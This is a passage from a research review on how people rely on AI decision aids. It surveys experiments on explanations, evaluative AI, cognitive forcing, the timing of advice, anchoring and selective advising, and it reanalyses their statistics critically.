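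Reasons did less harm when people could easily check them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to assess eight claims. Everyone saw an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict. Some also saw reasons for the verdict, and others saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Participants accepted the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either rate.

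Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people followed the links in earlier studies that linked to outside pages. The rate was probably higher because the documents were on the same screen. Explanations partly replaced reading. 83% opened all the documents when there was no explanation, but only 55% to 57% did so when there was one.

Because every participant saw the verdict and could open the evidence, the experiment can't show which of the two helps people more. The pilot interviews offer a hint, since volunteers who had to decide whether a claim was true often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanations. To get people to pay attention to the AI, Warren and colleagues then asked them whether to use its prediction or do more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim. The thesis *Enhancing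 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this study, so its correlations between trust and the use of explanations or evidence come from the same 208 participants.

### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed evaluative AI to help people test their own hypotheses. Fok and Weld place this design between showing evidence and giving a verdict. A diagnostic aid might suggest that diseases A and C are the most likely and, if the doctor asked about A, list the findings for and against it, rather than announce that the patient has A. The doctor chooses which options to examine and when. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working evaluative tool that shows evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses.

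Miller thinks recommendations may still be best for decisions made at scale. Evaluative AI demands more of its users, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with house prices in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants saw six features of a house and said how likely it was that the price was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the answer. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price ranges, without the answer.

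The researchers measured evidence with a quantity called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [chance of the feature if the option is true / chance of the feature if it is false]

If 60% of high-priced houses are very well built but only 20% of other houses are, good construction is evidence for a high price, with a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. If 10% of high-priced houses are old but 40% of other houses are, age is evidence against a high price, with a weight of log ¼, or about −1.4. The two weights add up to about −0.3. Assuming the features are independent, an old, well-built house's chance of a high price falls from about 33% to about 27%.

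Le and colleagues report that people who saw evidence on all three options made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than either of the other groups. They underrelied on it slightly more than people who saw the model's answer. The display did not fully hide that answer, though. When all the options are equally common, as they were in the researchers' data, the model's answer is the option with the highest total weight, so participants could have found it by adding up the figures. The experiment therefore compares a stated verdict with one that people have to work out, and working it out may have been part of the benefit.

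Kornowicz then ran a preregistered experiment that also included people without any aid. The 375 participants each saw 20 characteristics of four individuals, such as age and education, and estimated each person's chance of earning more than the median income. The aid was a simple statistical model that was right in 15 of the 20 cases in the researcher's pool. Kornowicz scored the estimates by their average squared error (the Brier score). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

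| What the participants saw | Average Brier score | Average time per person assessed |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| The model's estimate | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence only on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154). With only four judgments per participant, a moderate benefit or harm could easily have gone undetected. The time differences were clearer, as people who could see evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer per case, with no measurable benefit.

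Few people seemed to use the evidence to test their own hypotheses, as Miller had hoped they would. In the evaluative AI group, 63% opened the evidence on both sides in every round, usually opening one side within seconds of the other. When asked how they had decided, participants in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 personal characteristics, compared with 3.1 among unaided participants. Evidence without a verdict may therefore also lead people to think less about the case, although short written answers are an imperfect record of thinking.

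### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

People can be equally accurate with two displays and still make different mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such differences among 290 lay participants, who saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Some participants worked alone, and some explored evidence without a recommendation. The others saw a recommendation, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives.

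Benk and Miller borrowed their measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes:

sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. Someone who spots 80% of the real themes and wrongly reports 20% of the absent ones has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a threshold of 0. Someone who spots only 60% but wrongly reports only 8% has almost the same sensitivity, 1.66, and a higher threshold, 0.58.

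Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But every group that saw a recommendation had a lower threshold than the unaided participants, by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and 0.34 with an explanation added. The evidence-only group's threshold was 0.09 lower than that of the unaided participants, which was not a significant difference. Evidence-only participants took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who saw a bare recommendation took 28.9 seconds.

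Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. It would matter in their example of a forensic analyst, for whom a false match could mean accusing an innocent person. It is less clearly a problem in the experiment itself. Their model puts the starting threshold at 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common real themes are and how serious each kind of mistake is. The contrast with evidence-only participants is also uncertain, since the shifts of 0.09 and 0.19 each have a standard error of 0.06.

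Miller co-authored both the house-price and word-puzzle experiments. Only the house-price experiment found better decisions with evaluative AI, and Kornowicz's independent experiment found no benefit.

### Questions, and replies to the user's reasoning

An aid can also ask questions instead of giving a verdict. Danry and colleagues (2023) studied AI explanations phrased as questions, which leave the reader to draw the conclusion. *Thinking Assistants* (2023) applies a similar idea to conversation with Gradschool.chat, which helps students and junior researchers choose a research direction by asking them questions rather than telling them what to study. Such choices often have no correct answer, so the accuracy measures used for fact-checking do not apply.

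Other aids respond to reasoning that the user has already written down. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts and Zhang, 2025) compared one such aid, ExtendAI, which built on participants' own reasons for a decision, with RecommendAI, which gave recommendations. Every participant used both on an investment task. ExtendAI fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, while RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and took less mental effort.

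An aid that starts from what the user wrote may miss an option the user never considered, while an aid that makes its own proposal can supply that option but may draw the user away from their own good reasons. The comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding a verdict, because the aids also differed in how much participants had to write and what the AI had to work from.

### What short tasks with lay raters can show

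Most of these experiments paid members of the public to do a task for an hour or less. This lets researchers recruit hundreds of people, assign them to displays at random and use questions with known answers. Jain and colleagues could hardly have filled ten groups with professional fact-checkers. The verdict with reasoning misled ordinary readers even though they had been warned about it, which is good evidence about how people read such displays.

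Such experiments provide less evidence about specialists. Miller intended evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, which Kornowicz notes usually require specialist knowledge. Guessing the incomes of four strangers is a weak test of that use. Benk and Miller report that expertise did not protect people from the shift in threshold, but their experts were members of the public who knew more about the task. Chen and colleagues had to create private knowledge by putting an extra score on the screen. A real manager's knowledge of a candidate may be harder to put into numbers, and she may trust it more or less than a score.

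The participants also risked only a smaller payment if they made a mistake. No online task reproduces the fear of blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Experiments with pilots come closer to real working conditions. They compare cockpit displays of the aircraft's status with displays of the action the pilot should take.

Another limit is that these experiments were short. Kornowicz's participants made four judgments, and Benk and Miller's made 20 in about 35 minutes. When Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of workers, they found that the benefit of quotations had disappeared. To learn whether an explanation without a verdict teaches people to do the task better themselves, researchers also have to test them after removing the aid.

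What participants say about an aid is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, before most of these experiments took place. In Warren and colleagues' study, for example, participants found the explanations helpful but relied on the AI's verdict about as much without them.

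*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different decisions may need different forms of support. Some apparent conflicts between the experiments may also come from differences in when the verdict appeared. Jain and colleagues' workers could see the AI's material from the start, while Chen and colleagues' participants had to answer before they saw any advice.

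## Experiments on when the recommendation is shown

Someone who weighed evidence perfectly would reach the same conclusion whether they saw an aid's recommendation before or after answering for themselves, because the order adds no information. If the order does change people's decisions, they are giving too much weight to either the recommendation or their own first answer. Experiments on order can therefore test for anchoring in a way that comparing people with and without an aid cannot.

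Psychologists first studied human advisers, using a judge-advisor system in which one person, the judge, makes the decision after hearing from others. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, varied whether the judge saw the advisers' choices before forming a view or only after choosing alone. Raees and Papangelis describe how researchers on AI reliance have adopted this set-up, with a program as the adviser.

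Green and Chen (2019) made an early comparison of this kind with an algorithm that predicted loan defaults. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that people in that study made better decisions when they answered alone before seeing the recommendation. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites the same study as finding that people did not adjust their reliance on an algorithm to its accuracy.

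### Answering first, waiting and asking

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a deliberate pause to interrupt a snap diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues applied this idea, called cognitive forcing, to AI aids. They suspected that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of it, and rarely examine each recommendation and its explanation.

Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and proposed replacing the one with the second most carbohydrate, which contained little. Participants chose from lists of about ten options, so a random guess at the ingredient would be right about 10% of the time.

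Some participants worked without AI. Others saw its suggestions and an explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence shown when that confidence was low. The three forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanation but delayed them. In the first, participants answered and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

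| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people under forcing still did much worse than people who had never seen the AI. Over all meals, forcing made no difference. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, and on the rest, people under forcing seem to have rejected more good suggestions. They gained about 19 points on a quarter of the meals and lost about 5 points on the rest, for a net gain of about one point.

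Forcing seems to have made people slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more sceptical in general. It raised the share who rejected the AI's ingredient by about 16 percentage points when the AI was wrong and by only about 5 when it was right, though these are rough estimates from rounded averages.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs (answering first, waiting, and clicking a button), and they report the main results for all three together. These results therefore do not show which design worked and can't isolate the effect of order.

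Participants also answered four questions about how much they enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call Need for Cognition. High scorers gained more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, the share who picked both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, not a significant change for the low scorers. The difference was smaller for the ingredient alone, where the share rose from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't.

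People also found the forcing designs more complex than the immediate explanations. Across designs, the more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they did when its suggestions were wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could therefore end up with the one that protects users least from wrong suggestions.

### Extra time after the recommendation appears

Rastogi and colleagues left the recommendation on screen from the start and varied how long people had to think about it. They describe anchoring with a formula for how a person combines three sources of information:

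final odds = (odds from the case data)^α × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

In this model, an ideal reasoner has all three exponents equal to 1. Anchoring means that β is greater than 1, so the person gives the AI's prediction too much weight. Suppose someone has to predict whether a student will pass a course that half of students pass. The student's record favours a pass by 3 to 1. The AI predicts a fail, and the person believes it is right 70% of the time, which gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of a fail. An ideal reasoner would divide 3 by 7/3 and get odds of about 1.3 to 1 in favour of a pass. With β = 2, the odds of a pass fall to about 0.55 to 1, and the person predicts a fail.

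The formula treats the AI's prediction as independent of the case data, so even a person with β = 1 would double-count whatever evidence the two share.

In the first experiment, online workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to predict whether each of 36 students would pass. The researchers reversed eight of the AI's predictions to see whether workers would notice. Those with 25 seconds disagreed with the reversed predictions more often. In the second experiment, the AI lacked three facts that the workers could see, including how many hours the student studied. The researchers tried several policies for dividing up the time, such as giving people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Giving people the extra time and telling them whether the confidence was low or high helped them reject uncertain predictions that were wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same under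 every policy.

### Whether following good advice is anchoring

Collins (2025) objects to calling any of this a bias in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*. An AI's prediction carries information, unlike the irrelevant numbers in the classic anchoring experiments. Rastogi and colleagues had also told their workers that the AI was 85% accurate and picked training examples that made this seem true. Its real accuracy in the first experiment, including the reversed predictions, was 58%.

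In the student example, if the person believes that the AI is right 85% of the time, its prediction gives odds of 17 to 3 in favour of a fail. Combined with the odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a pass, this gives odds of about 0.53 to 1 for a pass, so an ideal reasoner with β = 1 also predicts a fail. A false belief about the AI's accuracy therefore produces almost exactly the same answer as a strong bias, and researchers cannot tell from the workers' answers which one caused them.

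Collins also objects that the first experiment reported only one statistical test of the effect of time, which barely reached significance, and that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. He adds that in the second, every change that made people reject more wrong predictions also made them reject more right ones. He thinks people usually anchor too little. As an example, he reanalysed data from Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), who let people alter a statistical model's forecasts. Small adjustments made no difference on average, and when people could change ten forecasts freely, they made them worse.

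The nutrition experiment supports him. The AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, so participants who always copied it would have beaten every group in the table by at least 18 points. People who saw the suggestion immediately lost about 21 points by rejecting it when it was right and gained only about 2 by rejecting it when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was also right 75% of the time, overriding it introduced an error more than twice as often as it corrected one. Overriding this AI at random would introduce three errors for every one corrected, so participants did not do much better than chance. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) had students estimate how much of a news article a person had written and then showed them advice. Their accuracy improved mainly when the advice was good and they used it.

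But none of this rules out anchoring. On the meals where the AI missed the right ingredient, half of the unaided participants found it, whereas almost nobody did after seeing the AI's suggestion. Following the AI was a good policy on average, but many of these people could have spotted the error if they had looked at the plate first. In a face-recognition experiment by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), an algorithm's judgments influenced participants even when the experimenters told them to ignore the algorithm, which is hard to explain as deliberate use of good advice.

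Collins's objection therefore undermines one kind of evidence, the finding that people with an aid do worse than people without one when the aid is wrong. Anyone who gave sensible weight to an imperfect adviser would do worse in those cases. The objection applies less to experiments in which everybody gets the same information in a different order.

### Face matching and deepfakes

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran three preregistered experiments of this kind, each with about 80 participants. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs, though participants were not told its accuracy.

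In the first experiment, participants saw the AI's verdict either with the photographs or only if they pressed a key. They asked for it on 27% of the pairs and then followed it more than usual, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy did not differ between the two designs, but when the AI was right, people did slightly better if they always saw its verdict. In the second experiment, they always saw the verdict but could also ask for a score for how similar the two faces were. They asked for it on 13% of the pairs and followed the AI less when they did, which suggests they asked when they already doubted the verdict. Again, the design made no difference to overall accuracy.

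In the third experiment, participants answered alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. They knew this rule, so if no verdict appeared, they could infer that the AI agreed with them. In effect, they had the same information as people who saw the verdict from the start. The table converts the published percentages into errors per 1,000 decisions.

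| Errors per 1,000 decisions | AI right (925) | AI wrong (75) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any advice | 98 | 19 | 117 |
| Verdict shown with the photographs | 56 | 21 | 77 |
| Answer first, verdict shown if it disagrees | 40 | 28 | 68 |

The difference between 77 and 68 errors was not statistically significant. The AI alone would have made 75 errors. Participants who answered first changed their answer in 59% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 16% of those where it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to a useful degree.

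Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice reduces overreliance but makes people reject more good advice, but the figures from this third experiment show the opposite. People who answered first made fewer errors when the AI was right and more when it was wrong, and both differences were statistically significant. The paper reports less overreliance because it counts only the cases in which the AI's verdict appeared. If people who answered first made the same mistake as the AI, no verdict appeared, so the case was not counted. People who saw the verdict from the start must often have made the same mistakes without being influenced by it, but those cases still count as overreliance.

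It is also unsurprising that people followed the verdict less often when it appeared only after they had disagreed with it, because that leaves out every case in which they already agreed.

*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* also found no effect of timing, in an experiment on deepfake detection. A large group of online participants got better at detecting deepfakes with AI advice, whether they saw it with the material or after giving a first answer.

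Forcing, extra time, having to request the recommendation and answering first therefore left lay participants' total accuracy about the same in the nutrition, student, face-matching and deepfake tasks. Green and Chen's loan experiment is the exception among the lay experiments. Among professionals, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues found that physicians were most accurate when they saw the AI's advice after making their own first diagnosis.

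The results differ when the AI is wrong. Forcing reduced errors in the nutrition task, while answering first increased them in face matching. One likely reason is that forcing can only help to the extent that people would otherwise follow the AI into avoidable mistakes, and they rarely did so in face matching. Seeing a wrong verdict from the start raised errors there only from 19 to 21 per 1,000 decisions, whereas in the nutrition task it cut the share of people who found the right ingredient from 49% to 8%.

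Some evidence suggests that people also hold on to their own first answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 participants solved puzzles alone and then saw the AI's answer. When the two differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching by 42%. The analysis controlled for whether each answer was right, so confidence kept people from switching even when it was misplaced. Fu and Hanaki found that students were more likely to revise their first estimates when the advice was further from them, but they moved a smaller share of the distance.

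### Warnings about accuracy

If people cannot know how much weight advice deserves, the designer can tell them. Carragher and Hancock (2023) found that people matching faces adjusted their reliance to a system's accuracy without being told what it was, which conflicts with Green and Chen's result. An earlier experiment by Kokje and colleagues kept the AI's real accuracy the same and changed only the accuracy figure shown to participants. Participants followed the AI more when the figure was higher, so a false figure would mislead them, as it may have misled Rastogi and colleagues' workers.

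The wording also seems to matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told some participants the AI's accuracy and others its risk of error. "Right 80% of the time" and "wrong 20% of the time" mean the same thing, but the second draws attention to the mistakes. Across three experiments in a medical setting, the researchers found that warnings could reduce how much people adopted the AI's biases in their own decisions.

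However, warnings did not stop the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study from overrelying on a verdict shown with reasoning. TRR 318, a German research collaboration on explanations in AI, reports an experiment in which people trusted the AI less as its advice got worse and did not fully regain their trust when it improved. A warning that was right about an early version of an aid could similarly leave people underrelying on a better one.

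Nobody has yet published a test that varies both when the advice appears and whether people get an accuracy warning. Suffel (2026), in *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, describes the design of one, a laboratory forecasting task modelled on aviation. Some participants will see the advice first and others will answer first, and half of each group will get an accuracy warning. Suffel expects participants to anchor on whichever answer comes first, the AI's or their own. Because they will make repeated forecasts, the experiment may show whether the effect of order fades as they learn how good the AI is.

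### Forcing during AI-assisted writing

Asking people to answer first is less practical when the AI produces a whole essay or report, because they would have to write one themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead interrupted people after the AI had finished. Their 214 participants reviewed the AI's work on five writing tasks, such as a summary of product reviews and a set of meeting minutes. For each task, they saw the AI's plan and the resulting draft. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans, for example by leaving out an essential step.

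Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. One group then went straight to a final rating and written comments. A second group had to work out what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. A third had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both. Ghosh and colleagues counted accepting a plan or draft that contained a planted error as overreliance.

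The group that looked for assumptions overrelied least, and the group that considered "what if" questions overrelied most. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the group without an exercise. The paper's claim that the assumptions exercise most effectively reduced overreliance therefore rests on a comparison with another exercise that may have increased it. Doing both exercises was no better than doing the assumptions exercise alone.

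The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the raw results. In the model, the assumptions exercise roughly halves the odds of an accurate judgment compared with no exercise. The model also ranks all four groups in the reverse order of the raw figures, and it gives people better odds on the tasks with planted errors, where the raw figures show them doing worse. Most likely, the model counted inaccurate judgments as accurate and accurate ones as inaccurate. If so, the adjusted result would favor the assumptions exercise, even over no exercise. Until someone checks the data, the experiment gives little reason to believe either conclusion.

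Another form of forcing asks people to reflect on an explanation. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which combining guided reflection with explanations reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. That task had a correct answer, but people reviewing an essay must also decide what counts as an error.

The assumptions exercise did not make the writing tasks feel significantly more demanding, although Buçinca and colleagues' participants had found cognitive forcing more complex. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, even though the people who answered them accepted more faulty work than any other group.

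## Experiments in which the aid speaks only on some cases

In Kokje and colleagues' third face-matching experiment, participants saw the AI's verdict only when it contradicted their own answer. Other researchers have built systems that estimate, for each case, whether advice would improve the person's answer, and show nothing if it would not.

### How a system learns when to advise

Advice helps when it corrects a mistake and does harm when it causes one, so the system has to estimate this difference:

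expected gain = chance that the advice corrects an error − chance that it causes one

In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person who followed the aid in half of the disagreements gained 10 correct answers and lost 5, so the advice was worth showing. But suppose that in one type of case, the person is right and the aid wrong three times as often as the reverse. Following the aid in half of the disagreements would then cause three errors for every one it corrected, so the system should withhold its advice in those cases.

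To teach a system to recognise such cases, researchers collect answers that people gave without help on cases with known outcomes. They label each answer by whether the aid came closer to the truth, then train a second model to predict the label from the facts of the case, the aid's estimate and the person's answer. If the system advises before the person answers, it must predict that answer too. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2025) describes Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about its user and learns which form of support suits them.

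### Advice on about a third of defendants

Noti and Chen (2022) tested a system that asks for the person's answer before it gives any advice, in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Their 1,096 online participants each estimated, for 50 defendants, the chance that the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, for example by missing a court date. An algorithm trained on 47,141 earlier cases made the same estimates. Noti and Chen trained the rule for when to advise on 6,250 unaided estimates from an earlier experiment.

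Participants who received advice answered alone first and could revise their answer only if the algorithm's estimate appeared. Noti and Chen scored each final estimate as 1 minus the squared error, so a 30% estimate for a defendant who then broke the terms scored 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Adopted the estimate exactly when it differed from theirs | Compliant defendants rated high-risk | Violators rated low-risk |
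|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 53% | 36% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% | 38% | 42% |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% | 39% | 44% |
| When the learned rule predicted a benefit | 0.781 | 74% | 23% | 51% |
| When it was in fact closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 72% | 20% | 38% |

The learned rule showed the estimate in 37% of cases and chose correctly whether to show it 74% of the time. Participants did significantly better under this rule than when they saw an estimate for every defendant. Those who got advice on random cases did worse than those who always got it, so showing less advice did not help by itself. The last row uses the real outcomes, which no system could know in advance, to show the most that a better rule could achieve.

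The gains look smaller next to some simple alternatives. The group with the learned rule scored 0.78, while the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. A participant who answered 30% every time would also have scored 0.78, because about a third of the defendants broke their terms. Noti and Chen also report a linear score, 1 minus the error, on which the learned-rule group beat the algorithm, 0.62 to about 0.60. This is weak evidence that people and the algorithm did better together, because someone who answered 0% for every defendant would have scored about 0.67, more than any of the five groups.

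With the learned rule, people also wrongly rated fewer compliant defendants as high-risk but missed more violators than any other group. The training labels probably explain this. Suppose the algorithm correctly puts a defendant's risk at 40% and a participant says 10%. The defendant will probably comply, which makes 10% closer to the outcome, so the rule withholds the estimate. If the participant had said 70%, the algorithm would probably be closer, and the rule would show its estimate. A rule trained this way tends to correct overestimates of risk and leave underestimates alone, although nobody intended it to.

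Noti and Chen also checked whether participants learned, using the answers they gave before seeing any advice. These first answers were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 52% of cases for people who never got advice, 58% for people who always did, and 62% with the learned rule. This share rose as participants worked through the 50 defendants only in the groups in the last two rows of the table. Measured against what the defendants did, first answers improved only slightly. Participants never learned the outcomes, so the algorithm's estimates were their only feedback.

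People who saw every estimate began to imitate the algorithm, which never predicted a risk of 0%. They almost stopped giving that answer, whereas people without advice gave it 10.5% of the time and people with the learned rule 11.0%. Noti and Chen regard this as a human strength that selective advice preserved, because answers of 0% were more accurate than participants' other answers. But those answers may have been more accurate because people gave them in the easiest cases.

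### Showing the answer, part of it or nothing

A system can also vary how much help it gives. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, for example, the options might be pilates and yoga, or running and rope skipping. The system could show a recommendation with an explanation, show the explanation alone, show both only if the participant clicked a button, or offer no help.

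The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help. They sorted the questions into 64 situations, according to the topic, whether the AI was right, the person's results so far and the person's Need for Cognition. For every combination of situation and kind of help, the system kept a value and updated it after each answer:

new value = old value + step × (reward + discount × best value in the next situation − old value)

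To maximise accuracy, the researchers rewarded correct answers and set the discount to zero. Each value then approaches the share of people who answered correctly with that help in that situation. If 80% were right with a recommendation and 60% without help, the system would show the recommendation. To maximise learning, they instead rewarded correct answers on later questions that people answered without help.

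In the first experiment, 316 participants answered 21 questions with help and then six without it. The AI was right on 15 of the 21, or 71.4%. The table shows results separately for people with high and low Need for Cognition.

| How the system chose the help | Accuracy with help, high | Accuracy with help, low | Accuracy afterwards, high | Accuracy afterwards, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To maximise accuracy | 75% | 70% | 61% | 56% |
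| To maximise learning | 66% | 68% | 61% | 66% |
| Always a recommendation and explanation | 67% | 65% | 63% | 64% |

The accuracy version beat the fixed design in both groups. People with high Need for Cognition also did better with it than the AI did alone, and much better than the 59% they scored without help. But the researchers supplied the information about when the AI was wrong, so the system did not have to work it out. Harvard's engineering school describes the system as taking the AI's confidence into account, but a real AI is sometimes confident and wrong. With only two options, a system that could identify every wrong recommendation could also choose the right answer without a person.

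Even with this perfect information, people answered only 75% of the questions correctly. Someone who accepted all 15 correct recommendations and got 59% of the other six questions right on their own would have scored 88%.

The results on learning were weaker. Among people with low Need for Cognition, those who had the learning version did better on the final test than those who had the accuracy version (66% against 56%), but only about as well as those who always saw the recommendation. In a second experiment with 964 participants, the accuracy version again produced the highest accuracy, but people who had the learning version no longer learned significantly more than those who had the accuracy version.

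Showing the explanation without the recommendation led to more overreliance than showing both. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only the explanation chose the wrong exercises 72% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw both. Readers could usually infer the recommendation from the explanation. For example, "Pilates supports flexibility goals" makes it clear which set the AI prefers. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was still true but concerned something less important, such as the intensity of running.

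### What withheld advice does to later advice

In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 68% of the time when it appeared only on randomly chosen cases and 31% of the time when it always appeared. Better advice cannot explain the difference, since the cases were chosen at random. Within the random group, too, people who happened to get less advice followed it more. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice and stop attending to it.

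Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that the effect of abstention on advice acceptance depends on how expert people think they are. They analysed eight personal-finance decisions by each of 455 online participants, who always answered before seeing any advice. Each decision had two good options among four or five. Some participants got advice every time. The others saw the message "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two decisions, both groups got the same kind of advice, which always recommended a good option.

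Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% of those who had experienced missing advice accepted the later advice, compared with 38.2% of those who always got it. Among the other 340, the corresponding rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect of missing advice differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016). Because the confident group was about a third the size of the other, the two opposite effects nearly cancel out across all participants.

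Missing advice seems to have kept confident people receptive rather than made them more so. When a confident participant's first answer was wrong, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before any went missing. Afterwards, acceptance was 67.2% among those who had missed some advice and 41.4% among those who had missed none.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental burden, because confident participants reported less of it when some advice was missing. But by their estimate, burden accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The comparison group may also have lost patience because, on the two decisions where the others saw no advice, the AI recommended the second good option to that group even if they had already picked the first. The researchers found no sign that such disagreements put people off, but they had few confident participants to test this with.

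All the advice in this experiment was correct, so accepting more of it could only help or make no difference. If some of the advice had been wrong, the same increase in acceptance could have produced more errors.

### Withholding the prediction or the decision

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, described earlier, gives less support to withholding advice. Showing the AI's probability on every case worked better than hiding it, and the best design let the AI alone decide the cases it was confident about.

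The systems in the two experiments differ in what information they have and what they can display. Noti and Chen's rule uses the person's own answer, which can show that the person is about to make a particular mistake. Agarwal and colleagues' system has only the AI's probability, but it can display that number. A reader who sees a calibrated probability of 52% already has reason to give the AI little weight, and learns more than if the system showed nothing.

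Noti and Chen's own results also favor automation, since an algorithm that decided every case would have had a better squared-error score than the people who had the learned advising rule. In court a judge must decide, so the rule may still be useful there. Elsewhere, the person may add least in the cases where the system is most confident that its advice will help.

### Silence as a signal

Missing advice also carries information. Noti and Chen's totals imply that the participant's first answer was at least as accurate as the algorithm's about 79% of the time when their rule withheld the estimate, compared with about 34% when the rule showed it. A participant who knew the rule could reasonably have taken silence as support for their first answer. But participants could not change that answer when no advice appeared, so the experiment could not show how people would act on silence. In Wolczynski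 and colleagues' experiment, the instructions said that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful, but the silences were random, so anyone who took silence as approval was mistaken.

Misreading silence can also do serious harm. Suppose a program rates 40 of 100 defendants as high-risk and 60 as low-risk, but displays only the high-risk ratings. If released, 24 of the first group and 6 of the second would offend again. A judge who detains above a 25% risk, and has no other information, should release the 60 defendants with no displayed rating, because their risk is 10%. If she thinks silence means the program made no assessment, she will assume the average risk of 30% and detain all 60, of whom 54 would not have offended again.

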